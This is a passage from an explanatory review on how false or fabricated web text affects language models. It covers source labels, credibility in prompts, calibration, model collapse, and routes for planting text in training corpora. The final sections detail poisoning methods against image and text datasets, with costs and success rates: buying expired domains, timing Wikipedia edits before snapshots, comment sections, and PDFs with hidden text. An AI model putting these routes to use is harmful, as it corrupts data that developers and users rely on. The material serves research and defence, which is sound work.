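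A model trained on labelled text scored 38.5 percent on TruthfulQA, compared with 35.2 percent for a model trained on the same amount of unlabelled text. This is only slight evidence that labels help a model tell truth from falsehood, because each score comes from one training run and at most 1,000 questions, and models trained on more unlabelled text or more carefully selected unlabelled text scored 37.8 percent.

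The labels also affected answers after training. On a set of common-sense questions, the model scored 60.9 percent when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6 percent when it began with the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses that sounded like quiz sites helped too. A reputable-sounding name might therefore also help an unknown outlet, but Gao and colleagues did not test whether such a name makes a model accept a false claim.

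Labels may help for reasons that have little to do with a source's reputation. Gao and colleagues replaced web addresses with scrambled codes, among other experiments, and concluded that labels help mainly by grouping pages from the same source. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full web addresses matched the results of standard training with 40 percent fewer tokens, while labels for quality or topic made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that the domain alone helped less than the full address, since the rest of the address usually indicates the topic.

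Labels can also help models learn useful facts when much of the training data is junk. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) describes models trained on synthetic biographies in which seven-eighths of the tokens were junk, meaning random facts about a vast number of other people. The models learned the useful biographies much more slowly, but adding a special token to the start of each useful document largely solved the problem. Highly repetitive junk did not cause this slowdown. However, the junk did not contradict the useful facts, so the experiment tested how models handle distraction, not false claims.

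These experiments show that models can use information about a page's source, but not which of two conflicting claims a model would accept, because the researchers mostly measured general accuracy. A label that states a page's reliability may not be enough to make models discount false claims. Slocum and colleagues put warnings on false documents, but the warnings did little to reduce belief in plausible claims. This may be partly because the warnings, unlike the random strings, had not appeared with false statements earlier in training.

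### Reading a source in the prompt

Most recent tests put the claim and its source in the prompt. They measure how a model responds to text it is given, as in retrieval, but do not show what it would learn from training on the same text.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or organisation. They measured source preference as

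preference = P(answer A | sources named) − P(answer A | no sources named)

If naming the sources raises the probability of answer A from 50 to 65 percent, the preference for A's source is 15 percentage points. Overall, the models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Every model also preferred a claim with a named source to one marked as having none, even though the researchers had made up all the names.

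Repetition reversed these preferences, and it mattered far more than adding a second source. When a social media user's table appeared twice and the government's table once, all 13 models switched to the user's version, with an average shift of 30 points. The shift was 34 points when the two copies came from different users. But when a single copy named both users as its sources, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favored the government's version.

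Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but often not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained one small model to give the same answer with and without repeated text, and also told it to consider credibility. In one comparison, this cut the effect of repetition by 79 percent and kept 72.5 percent of the original source preference. Training corpora still contain reworded copies after deduplication, but no one has tested whether repetition overrides a source's record during training.

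Models also have trouble ignoring a source when told to. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) measured this with documents that a language model wrote about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters, in the style of sources ranging from an encyclopedia to fan fiction. The researchers told each model to disregard untrustworthy sources, then gave it three tasks. In the first, only an unreliable document contained the answer, and the model was supposed to say it didn't know. In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document disagreed. In the third, the model had to write a summary without using the unreliable document. The table gives the range of error rates when the unreliable document was a 4chan post, fan fiction or an unattributed rant.

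| Model | Only an unreliable source (% errors) | Two conflicting sources (% errors) | Summary (% errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99–100 | 10–28 | 20–46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37–71 | 3–16 | 5–25 |
| o4-mini | 96–100 | 1–7 | 24–42 |
| o3 | 99–100 | 1–28 | 41–56 |

The models did much better when a reliable source was available for comparison. When asked, they could identify which sources were more reliable, so an inability to judge reliability does not explain their failures on the first task. In one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated that a fan fiction page was not a factual source and then named a grant programme that appeared only on that page. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

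Errors were more common with real news articles. When Ahdritz and Kleiman paired Reuters articles with similar ones from unreliable sites and inserted conflicting details, GPT-4o's error rate rose to 28.8 percent, from an average of 20.3 percent on the synthetic documents, and Gemini's rose from 9.3 to 24.0 percent. They suggest that the articles' similar styles made them harder to tell apart. This gives some support to the concern about imitation, though only when models read articles, not when they train on them.

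In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026), models followed a false claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source. Official output from a lookup tool was especially persuasive, but most models shifted their answers nearly as much when a user merely said that the tool had given that answer.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) compares models' responses with the mathematically correct one. The prompt described a predictor that picks the right option out of four with probability *r* and otherwise chooses one of the wrong options at random. By Bayes' rule, its vote for an option should change that option's log-odds by

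ln(3*r* / (1 − *r*))

At 25 percent reliability, the predictor's vote carries no information, so the odds a model gives that answer should not change. At 1 percent, they should fall by a factor of 33. Both models in the experiment moved towards the predictor's choice at 25 percent and even at 0 percent, and they moved further at 1 percent than at 5 percent. Merely mentioning an answer seems to raise the odds models give it, regardless of the source's stated reliability.

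### What is true and what sounds true

The persona hypothesis leaves open whether models track truth or only features that usually accompany it. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on checkpoints of Olmo 3 in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. They first showed the model examples that were obviously true or obviously false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. These examples fit two rules equally well, one about what is true and one about what sounds true. They then asked about claims for which the two rules give different answers. For example, a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, although that sounds false, and many people would accept the false claim that frogs are reptiles.

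During pretraining, the models moved back and forth between the two rules instead of improving steadily, while their scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Swings in the study's other tests could be extreme. In an arithmetic test where the example answers ran 1, 2, 3, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 81 percent at one checkpoint, 0 percent after another 20 billion tokens, and 82 percent after 20 billion more.

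A checkpoint that fails may still contain the right fact but apply the wrong rule to it. Wen and colleagues suspect that the text in each stretch of training helps determine which rule the model applies, but they did not test fabricated pages. Because results swing between checkpoints, if two models trained on different corpora differ at a single checkpoint, the difference may come from when they were tested rather than from the corpora.

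### Testing authorship separately from repetition

An assessor could test whether authorship matters in training by training copies of the same model on the same false claim, changing only the stated author and outlet. One copy would be trained on the claim with a credible author and outlet, another with an invented author and outlet, and a third with no author or outlet. The facts should be fictional or obscure, so that the model has little prior knowledge of them, and each claim should appear in all three conditions across runs. A control copy should be trained on a true version of the same text.

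The number of documents and their wording must be the same in every version. If the invented author's claim appeared in 1,000 documents and the credible author's in 100, a stronger belief in the first would not be evidence of how authorship affects the model. The assessor can vary the number of copies in a separate experiment, to see how many it takes for the model to believe a less credible source over a more credible one.

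The test questions should not name an author, because the answers would then reflect the model's response to the name in the prompt as well as what it learned in training. Suppose the margin in favour of the false claim is 1.2 after training with a credible author, 1.1 with an invented one and 0.4 with none. The model would then be giving weight to the presence of an author but barely distinguishing a credible author from an invented one. The assessor should repeat the comparison over several training runs and checkpoints, and test the model's decisions as well as its answers to direct questions.

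A model cannot be expected to discount an invented author who looks exactly like an obscure real one. The test therefore needs a fourth version, in which the author's other statements conflict with the rest of the corpus. If the model still gives this author's claims as much weight as the credible author's, it has failed to use evidence that was in its training data. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark, Learn2Discern, that distinguishes misjudging a source from failing to act on a correct judgement. An assessor can make the same distinction by asking the model afterwards how reliable each author is.

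The author's name must also survive text extraction, or the model will have no author to discount.

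## Testing a model's confidence and its knowledge of rare facts

An assessor has to measure a model's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy, separately, because a count of right and wrong answers does not show whether false pages have harmed it. This matters most for obscure facts, since a few pages may make up all of a model's training data about them.

### Measuring calibration

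A common summary score for calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The assessor asks the model many questions, records its confidence in each answer and sorts the answers into bins by confidence. Then

ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

Here is an example with 100 answers in three bins.

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence (%) | Correct (%) | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE (points) |
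|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 30 | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| Middle | 30 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 3 |
| High | 50 | 90 | 70 | 20 | 10 |

The expected calibration error is 14 percentage points. Most of it comes from the high-confidence bin, where the model is wrong three times as often as its confidence implies.

A model can have a low ECE and still know little. This model gets 55 of the 100 questions right. If it had given every answer a confidence of 55 percent, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Accuracy measured on a small bin is also unreliable. The high bin has 50 answers, so its 70 percent accuracy has a margin of error of about 13 points.

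The assessor must also decide whether to measure confidence as the probability of the chosen answer, the share of repeated attempts that agree, or a number that the model states. These can differ, so a comparison between two models should use the same measure for both. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks encourage guessing because they give no credit for "I don't know". A calibration test should let the model decline to answer, and the assessor should report how often it does.

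### Matching the corpus but not the world

Pretraining trains a model to give each continuation roughly the probability it has in the corpus. Suppose ten independent pages give the year a company was founded, and seven have the correct year while three have the same wrong one. A model that reproduces these frequencies exactly gives the correct year a probability of 70 percent. That is well calibrated if the majority is right about 70 percent of the time when pages split seven to three, but underconfident if the majority is nearly always right.

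Now suppose that 20 other sites copy one of the false pages. The correct year then appears on 7 of 30 pages, so its probability falls to 23 percent and that of the false year rises to 77 percent. The copies add no evidence about the company, but the model still matches its corpus perfectly. On a set of questions distorted in this way, the model would be 77 percent confident and always wrong, so its ECE would be 77 points.

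Removing duplicates restores the 70 percent only if the software detects the copies. If the copiers reworded the page and MinHash detected 10 of the 20 copies, the correct year would appear on 7 of 20 pages, or 35 percent. Deduplication can also reduce the share of true pages. If the seven correct pages were reprints of one press release, only one would remain, alongside the three false pages.

Real models may not reproduce frequencies so faithfully. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) also considers a model that always states the majority claim. Such a model would always give the correct year before the copying and never afterwards. It would also be slower to learn that a fact had changed. In Le's simulation, people who had looked up the facts themselves had to supply 32 percent of the training text, instead of 12 percent, to keep the model equally accurate.

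### Facts that appear only once

A model would make mistakes about rare facts even if its corpus contained no errors. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved this for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model cannot work out from other facts. Leaving out some small terms, their result is

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration

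The number of facts that appear only once in a corpus gives a good estimate of how many facts are missing from it. A calibrated model assigns some probability to the missing facts, but it cannot tell which of the many plausible statements are true. If 20 percent of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to give false answers for at least 20 percent of birthdays. They expect more errors when the corpus contains false statements. Miscalibration here means a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the true distribution of statements, which is related to expected calibration error (ECE) but not the same.

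Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this with very simple models that learned film facts from pairs of neighbouring words. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to 50 percent. The researchers then repeated some of the training examples, in some cases as few as 5 percent. This made the models overconfident in those facts but reduced false statements by up to 40 percent. Web publishers do not choose what to copy by its accuracy, so repetition on the web could just as easily make a model overconfident in a falsehood. Miao and Kearns did not test that, because all of their training facts were true.

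An assessor can check rare facts separately by grouping test questions by how many independent documents state each fact, then reporting accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) for each group. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency strongly predicts whether a model recalls it. A single average could therefore hide damage to the model's knowledge of rare facts if most of the questions are about well-documented ones.

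### How the choice of web text affects confidence

In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) studied how pretraining data affects a model's confidence and whether the effect lasts through instruction tuning, which is post-training on sample instructions and answers. They trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material, then tested them on 20 multiple-choice benchmarks before and after instruction tuning.

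Their measure of calibration, which they call alignment, is the correlation between a model's accuracy and its average confidence across the benchmarks in a category. It is positive if the model is more confident on the benchmarks where it does better. Unlike ECE, alignment ignores overconfidence that is the same on every benchmark. A model whose confidence was 30 points too high on all of them would have a perfect alignment of 1 but an ECE of at least 30 points. Each category has only four to seven benchmarks, so one unusual result can change the correlation considerably.

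Some patterns lasted through instruction tuning. Alignment on science questions was between 0.75 and 0.83 at both sizes, before and after tuning, while on common-sense questions it stayed near zero or slightly below. But a mixture's effect on confidence before tuning predicted its effect afterwards less well in the larger model, where the average correlation was about 0.4, compared with 0.7 in the smaller one. For accuracy, the same correlation was about 0.5 in the smaller model and 0.6 in the larger one. A developer who picks a corpus for its effect on accuracy therefore cannot assume that its effect on confidence will last as well.

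Fan and colleagues also compared RefinedWeb, a lightly filtered web collection, with FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages that a classifier rates as educational.

| Model and stage | Task | Change in accuracy with FineWeb-Edu (points) | Alignment with RefinedWeb | Alignment with FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 million, pretrained | Whether one sentence follows from another | +5.0 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
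| 1 billion, pretrained | Whether one sentence follows from another | −4.4 | −0.26 | −0.10 |
| 240 million, pretrained | Science | +2.1 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 1 billion, pretrained | Science | +2.5 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 1 billion, instruction-tuned | Meaning of words and sentences | −0.4 | 0.11 | −0.44 |

Strict filtering can therefore maintain or improve accuracy while making confidence a worse guide to it. In the last row, for example, accuracy barely changed but alignment fell by 0.55. The effect also depends on model size. On the sentence-inference tasks, filtering greatly reduced alignment in the smaller model but slightly raised it in the larger one. A developer who tested the filter only on a small model could draw the wrong conclusion about a large one.

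The FineWeb-Edu and RefinedWeb mixtures differed in their code collections as well as their web text, but the code probably doesn't explain the drop in the first row. The small model trained on DCLM, a third web collection that came with the same code as FineWeb-Edu, had an alignment of 0.54 on those tasks.

Fan and colleagues suggest that educational filtering removes varied language that small models need for good calibration. They did not test that explanation or count the fabricated pages in each collection.

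### Whether confident answers survive misleading context

A model can give the same correct answer every time and still abandon it easily. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 attempts. After the model was shown a conversation in which other AI agents all gave the same wrong answer, its accuracy fell from 100 to 33.8 percent. Agreement between repeated answers, a common measure of confidence, did not predict this drop.

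Xu and colleagues looked for a better warning sign in the model's answers to related questions. One of their examples asks for the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, who was Marcelo Viana. A model that also knows about the rest of Viana's career might be harder to mislead. For each fact, they calculated a neighbourhood consistency score:

score = p(main answer correct) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

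Here p₁ to pₘ are the shares of attempts in which the model correctly answers each of *m* related questions. If it always gets the main question right but gets two related ones right only 90 and 40 percent of the time, the score is 1 × √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6. The dataset has 2,000 facts, each with about eight related questions on average.

The researchers then took facts that each model had answered correctly every time and compared the 35 percent with the lowest scores to the 35 percent with the highest. The table shows how far accuracy fell after other agents gave the model misleading input, in tests milder than the unanimous conversation.

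| Model | Fall for low-scoring facts (%) | Fall for high-scoring facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 22.6 | 11.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 28.3 | 18.7 |

High-scoring facts were more robust in all four models, but the score may partly measure how well known a fact is. When Xu and colleagues had another model rate each fact's popularity from 1 to 10, the median was about 7 for high-scoring facts and 4 for low-scoring ones. The table also leaves out replies in which a model declined to answer, and the reasoning version declined more often for low-scoring facts.

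Asking a model to reconsider its answer usually helped. When asked to reconsider, Qwen3's accuracy on low-scoring facts fell by 16.0 percent instead of 28.8 percent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning was less reliable, and made Qwen2.5's accuracy fall by 31.6 percent instead of 25.7 percent. Across Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the gap between the two groups of facts did not consistently shrink as the models got larger.

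In another experiment, Xu and colleagues taught a model 100 facts it had got wrong. After training on reworded questions and answers, it got 92.4 percent right, but only 30.9 percent when the prompt contained misleading material. With a second method, which trained the model to give the same answer amid related and unrelated text, it got 93.0 percent right without misleading material and 60.6 percent with it. A test of facts learned from many similar pages should therefore include misleading context, because direct questions may make that knowledge look more secure than it is.

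### Repeated training on machine-written text

Models can also lose rare facts when they learn from the output of earlier models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes this process, called model collapse. Rare content disappears first, and after more generations the models' output becomes narrow and bears little resemblance to the original text.

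Chance alone can cause the first stage. Suppose one document in a million states a certain fact, and a model that reproduces this frequency perfectly generates a million documents for its successor. The chance that none of them states the fact is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37 percent. If that happens, a successor trained only on those documents cannot learn the fact. A fact stated in one document out of every thousand would almost never disappear this way.

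Shumailov and colleagues tested the process by training OPT-125m, a model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. They then trained each new copy on text generated by the previous one. The models became worse at predicting the original text and began to produce sequences that the first model would never have generated. When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original data in every generation, performance fell only slightly.

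Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained models on text generated by earlier models. In some runs, each generation's text replaced the previous data, and in others it was added to all the earlier data. Replacement increased the models' prediction error, while accumulation left it the same or lower. Using a larger set of purely generated text only slowed the increase, so the benefit of accumulation did not come from size alone.

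A simplified linear model shows why. With replacement, each round adds one unit of error, so ten rounds add ten units. With accumulation, round *i* adds at most about 1/*i*² units, because the new text is a shrinking share of the total. Ten rounds then add at most about 1.55 units, and the sum never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. The language experiments were less realistic in that their "real" data were children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They therefore tested whether it helps to keep the original text, but couldn't test whether human text helps.

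The main disagreement is therefore over whether the original data stay in the training set. Shumailov and colleagues' theory assumes that each model learns only from its predecessor's output. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) consider this unrealistic because earlier web data remain available after a model is trained. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation experiments, so *Position* is not independent of them.

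The sides also use different definitions of collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one study, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Its researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because the error had stopped rising. Average error can stay stable while rare content disappears. Schaeffer and colleagues do not expect average error to rise catastrophically, but they expect models to lose some rare content, though they do not know how much.

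Le measured this loss directly in two series of models. The first, simple models that predict each word from the previous two, used Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. The second, OPT-125m models, used Wikipedia text. Le trained each generation on a mixture of new human text and the previous model's output. The table shows how many of the rare words in the first training corpus remained in the last one.

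| Human text in each generation (%) | Simple models: rare words left after 12 generations (%) | OPT-125m: rare words left after 10 generations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 59 |
| 10 | 49 | 69 |
| 30 | 75 | 81 |
| 50 | 86 | 89 |

The simple models' results almost exactly matched what random sampling would produce, as in the one-in-a-million example. OPT-125m kept more rare words when it received no new human text, probably because each generation restarted from the original pretrained model. About a quarter of longer web pages were machine-written in August 2026, so even the last row has a larger share of generated text than the crawled web as a whole. That share is about the same as Graphite found among new articles.

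When Le kept every earlier corpus, the simple models lost no rare words, which supports the accumulation argument. Their perplexity, a measure of error in predicting human text, still rose by 30 to 40 percent.

Models can also repeat facts that are out of date. Le invented 2,000 people who sometimes moved between cities, and trained OPT-125m on text that was 30 percent human-written and up to date. When nobody moved, models that each continued training from the previous one gave the right city for 65 percent of people. When 40 percent of people moved in each generation, they gave the right city for 28 percent and an outdated one for another 21 percent. Models trained only on current text gave outdated answers for at most 3 percent. A corpus that keeps all its old pages might cause similar errors, although Le did not test keeping old text when people moved.

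Filtering generated text can worsen the loss of rare content. When Le kept only the half of OPT-125m's output that the model rated most probable, 5 percent of the rare words remained after ten generations, compared with 57 percent when Le kept a random half. Corpus developers use other quality scores, but any score that favours typical text could have a similar effect.

Other recent work leaves open whether accumulation is enough. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites research arguing that accumulation only delays collapse, and suggests that developers may need to add new human data in every generation. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) argues that the harm from generated text depends on whether it comes from models with no stable source of information. Proposed remedies may be hard to use on web data because, according to *SynthSentry* (2026),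 they assume that the developer controls the training loop, knows which model generated the text or has labels for it.

### The missing evidence on fabricated pages

There is very little direct evidence on whether the fabricated pages already on the web harm models' calibration. Fan and colleagues compared whole web collections, Xu and colleagues put the misleading material in prompts, and the collapse experiments used generated text that was not published to deceive. Churina and colleagues did train models on false text, but they found a stable share of ambiguous answers, which is not a measure of confidence.

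Researchers could test this with a corpus in which auditors have identified a group of fabricated pages. They would train one model on the full corpus and another with those pages replaced by the same amount of genuine text on the same subjects, then compare the two models' ECE on facts that the fabricated pages mention and on equally rare facts that they do not. They would repeat the test at several model sizes and after instruction tuning, since Fan and colleagues' results suggest that an effect found in a small pretrained model may reverse.

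## Judging whether planted text can reach a corpus

The experiments on beliefs and confidence put false text directly into the training data. A poisoner has to plant it on the web, where other people decide what to crawl and what to keep. Researchers have measured three ways planted text might reach a corpus. Buying expired web domains mainly threatens image datasets, and editing Wikipedia just before someone copies it affects a small part of most English corpora. Posting in public comment sections could reach more pages, but the evidence for it comes from a simulation.

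### Datasets that store addresses

Some image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, without the images themselves. LAION-400M, from the nonprofit LAION, has about 400 million addresses, each with a caption. LAION says in *Questions, answered* that it discarded the photos after scoring how well they matched their captions, so anyone who wants to train on them must download them again. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, give storage costs, privacy and copyright as the usual reasons for distributing a dataset this way.

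The content at each address can change while the list stays the same. An address that led to a photo of an apple when LAION checked it may lead to something else when a researcher downloads from it two years later. Carlini and colleagues call deliberately exploiting this change "split-view poisoning" because the dataset's maintainer and its users see different content.

Expired domains make the gap easy to exploit. If an owner stops paying for a domain, anyone can buy the name and decide what every address on it returns. The dataset's list stores the captions, so the buyer can change the images but not the text.

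Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten datasets in May and August 2022. Expired domains had hosted 0.71 percent of the images in LAION-400M, 1.51 percent of those in the similar COYO-700M, and 6.48 percent of those in PubFig, a 2010 set of celebrity faces. Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones can have them too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1 percent of its images were already on expired domains that someone could have bought for less than $1,000 in total.

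At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M (roughly 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (roughly 75,000) for a year. The researchers used 0.01 percent as their benchmark because earlier experiments had poisoned image models at about that rate.

The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the image requests to find out whether people were still downloading these datasets. They did not poison anything, and answered every request with a standard "not found" message, which download programs skip. They counted a download only when requests from one internet address covered at least 90 percent of the dataset's images on the six domains, and at least half of that address's requests were for those images. By this strict rule, they recorded more than 800 downloads in six months.

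Carlini and colleagues also searched for signs that someone had already used this method. In CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images, they found one domain that had changed hands and now returned different images, but its new owner was a domain trader who answered every request with an advertisement. They found no suspicious case in LAION-400M, but more than 4 million of its domains hosted at least one altered image, and they inspected only a few thousand of them. The search ended in 2022, so it cannot rule out later attempts.

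### Snapshots of Wikipedia

Wikimedia publishes complete snapshots of Wikipedia and does not want people to crawl the live site. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot made before then keeps the vandalised version, and so does any corpus built from it. In 2022 the snapshot program went through the English articles in a predictable order over nearly a day, so someone could estimate when it would reach a particular article and edit that article shortly before. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

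The researchers combined their predictions of the snapshot times with 18 months of records showing how long editors took to undo changes, and made no test edits themselves. They estimate that if someone had made one malicious edit to every article, 6.5 percent of those edits would have reached the snapshot. This figure is better understood as the average chance that a single edit would last long enough, because nobody could have altered 6.5 percent of Wikipedia in practice. The site limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive users.

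The same method gave estimates from 0.95 to 25.3 percent for 35 other languages, with a median of 8.2 percent. Twenty-two of them were more exposed than English, mostly because a smaller Wikipedia takes less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. Multilingual corpora also tend to rely more on Wikipedia. Smaller languages are therefore more exposed to this kind of poisoning, and they are also more exposed to large content farms.

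Wikipedia is a small part of a modern English corpus. Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used to train Olmo 3. A false edit there could still affect what a model learns about a fact that few other pages mention.

### What the defences cost

Carlini and colleagues recommend that the maintainer of a list of image addresses publish a hash of each image. The download program then hashes each file it receives and discards any file whose hash differs from the published one. This prevents substitution as long as the published hash came from the genuine image.

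The drawback of checking hashes is that websites often resize or recompress their images, which changes the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the original files. Checking hashes would therefore discard 1.8 million of the available images, or 62 percent, even though nearly all of them had probably changed in harmless ways. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but it offers little protection because someone can design a harmful image to match the original's hash.

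For Wikipedia, one proposal is to copy the articles in random order, so that nobody can predict when the program will reach a given page. If editors take an average time to find vandalism and the whole snapshot takes longer, then

share of articles protected = 1 − (average review time / duration of snapshot)

With an average review time of 2.5 hours and a snapshot that takes 24 hours, this is about 90 percent, assuming the vandal does not keep restoring the edit.

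The other proposal is to hold each snapshot back and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90 percent within a day, so a one-day delay would remove most of them. The drawbacks are that the snapshot would be older and someone would have to decide whose corrections to trust. Neither proposal would stop a false statement that looks correct to editors, and Slocum and colleagues found that plausible falsehoods are the easiest to implant in a model.

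### Which datasets their maintainers repaired

Carlini and colleagues informed the maintainers of all ten datasets. The face datasets PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but most programs for downloading them didn't check the hashes. Maintainers added hashes to CC3M, its larger successor CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B, a later collection of more than 5 billion images. When the final version of the study appeared, COYO-700M had only perceptual hashes and the face dataset VGG Face had none. Three datasets released after the first version of the study also lacked hashes.

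Hashes work only if people check them. About three-quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains came from one download program, img2dataset. Carlini and colleagues added a hash check to it, but the check is off by default. The program's documentation recommends it to users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some rejected images are still good. An assessor therefore needs to know whether the dataset came with hashes and whether the developer turned on the check.

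According to LAION (2024), the organisation computed hashes for all of LAION-5B in March 2023 in response to the poisoning study. It withdrew the dataset that December, after a Stanford researcher found links to suspected child sexual abuse images, and released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B in August 2024. LAION compared its stored hashes with lists from child protection organisations, which let it remove matching links without opening them.

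LAION also argues that the hashes prevent unknown images from entering a training set, but this is true only for users who turn on the check. Because LAION had discarded its own copies, the hashes may also come from a later download rather than from the images that its filters originally scored.

Some newer datasets included hashes from the start. *DataComp* (2023) describes CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images listed with a SHA-256 hash for each image as a safeguard against poisoning. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out that users still have to download the images from the live web, so the protection again depends on whether they check the images against the hashes.

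Wikimedia ended its mid-month snapshots in January, so new copies now appear once a month (Wikimedia, 2026). This gives a vandal fewer opportunities, but doesn't reduce the chance that a bad edit ends up in any one snapshot. Wikimedia also introduced a new export system with SHA-256 checksums (Wikimedia, *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*, 2025). A checksum confirms that a user has received the file Wikimedia published, but it can't detect vandalism that was already in the file.

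Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025) gives a more reliable service as the purpose of the new system, and does not list a random order or a holding period among the changes. The new exports come from an internal database, so the timing that Carlini and colleagues measured in 2022 may not apply to them. The older system still produces a widely used file of current articles. The 6.5 percent estimate is therefore out of date, but no newer measurement shows whether the risk has risen or fallen.

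### Why text corpora are different

Text corpora usually contain the text itself, taken from saved copies of the pages, so buying one of the domains a year later doesn't change the text in the corpus. The $60 figure is therefore not the price of poisoning a language model's web corpus.

Expired domains can still affect later crawls. When The Unofficial Apple Weblog changed hands, its new articles became available to any crawler that visited. A hash cannot flag these articles because there is no correct version to compare them with. Carlini and colleagues note that Common Crawl has no trusted original copy or team of editors to find bad changes, and that honest publishers change their pages all the time.

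Copied pages could easily satisfy a proposed rule to trust content only if it appears on many different websites. The Slovak finance content farm alone used thousands of subdomains, so a developer would have to count independent publishers instead of web addresses, which is much harder to automate.

Lists of trusted domains can also go out of date. In *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese (2026) studied this problem in other systems that depend on domain ownership, some of which verify it only once. In Maven Central, a library of Java software, 15 percent of publishers' registered names were linked to domains that had since expired or changed hands. The share was 24 percent for one method of connecting domains to cryptocurrency wallets, while an alternative method avoids the problem by checking ownership at every use. These figures do not measure training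 corpora, but they suggest that developers should recheck a list of trusted domains before each new crawl.

Storing the original file does not always show what a model will read, either. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) examines PDFs that display one text to a person and give another to an extraction program. Many extraction programs and language model services were vulnerable. Some lightweight defences helped but did not stop every case. Olmo 3's training mix includes academic PDFs, so an auditor should read the extracted text as well as the displayed document. A hash would not reveal the difference, because both texts come from the same unchanged file.

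### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues studied planting text through comment sections, which doesn't require buying a site or knowing which sites a corpus will include. Many web pages let visitors post comments, and a crawler may save those comments along with the article. The researchers estimated the probability that such text would be included, using 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl crawl. They first counted the pages with comment sections. They then replaced existing comments in stored copies of those pages with test passages averaging about 38 words, and ran the pages through the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3.

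| Stage | Share that passes (%) | Pages left out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4 | 3,400 |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9 | 2,445 |
| Rule filters keep the page | 28.8 | 704 |
| Language filter keeps the page | 40.4 | 284 |
| Quality filter keeps the page | 47.1 | 134 |

The three filters together keep 5.5 percent of pages, so the full estimate is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

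The paper's introduction gives 0.15 percent, but multiplying the rates for each stage gives 0.13 percent. The simulated filters seem realistic, because the rule and language filters together kept 11.6 percent of the pages with comments, not far from the 15 percent that passed the same kinds of filter when the Olmo developers processed their web captures.

This percentage is a share of all crawled pages, most of which have no comments. It measures how much of the web this route would expose if someone posted on every page with a comment section. It doesn't predict how much planted text a corpus will contain or how likely a particular comment is to reach the corpus.

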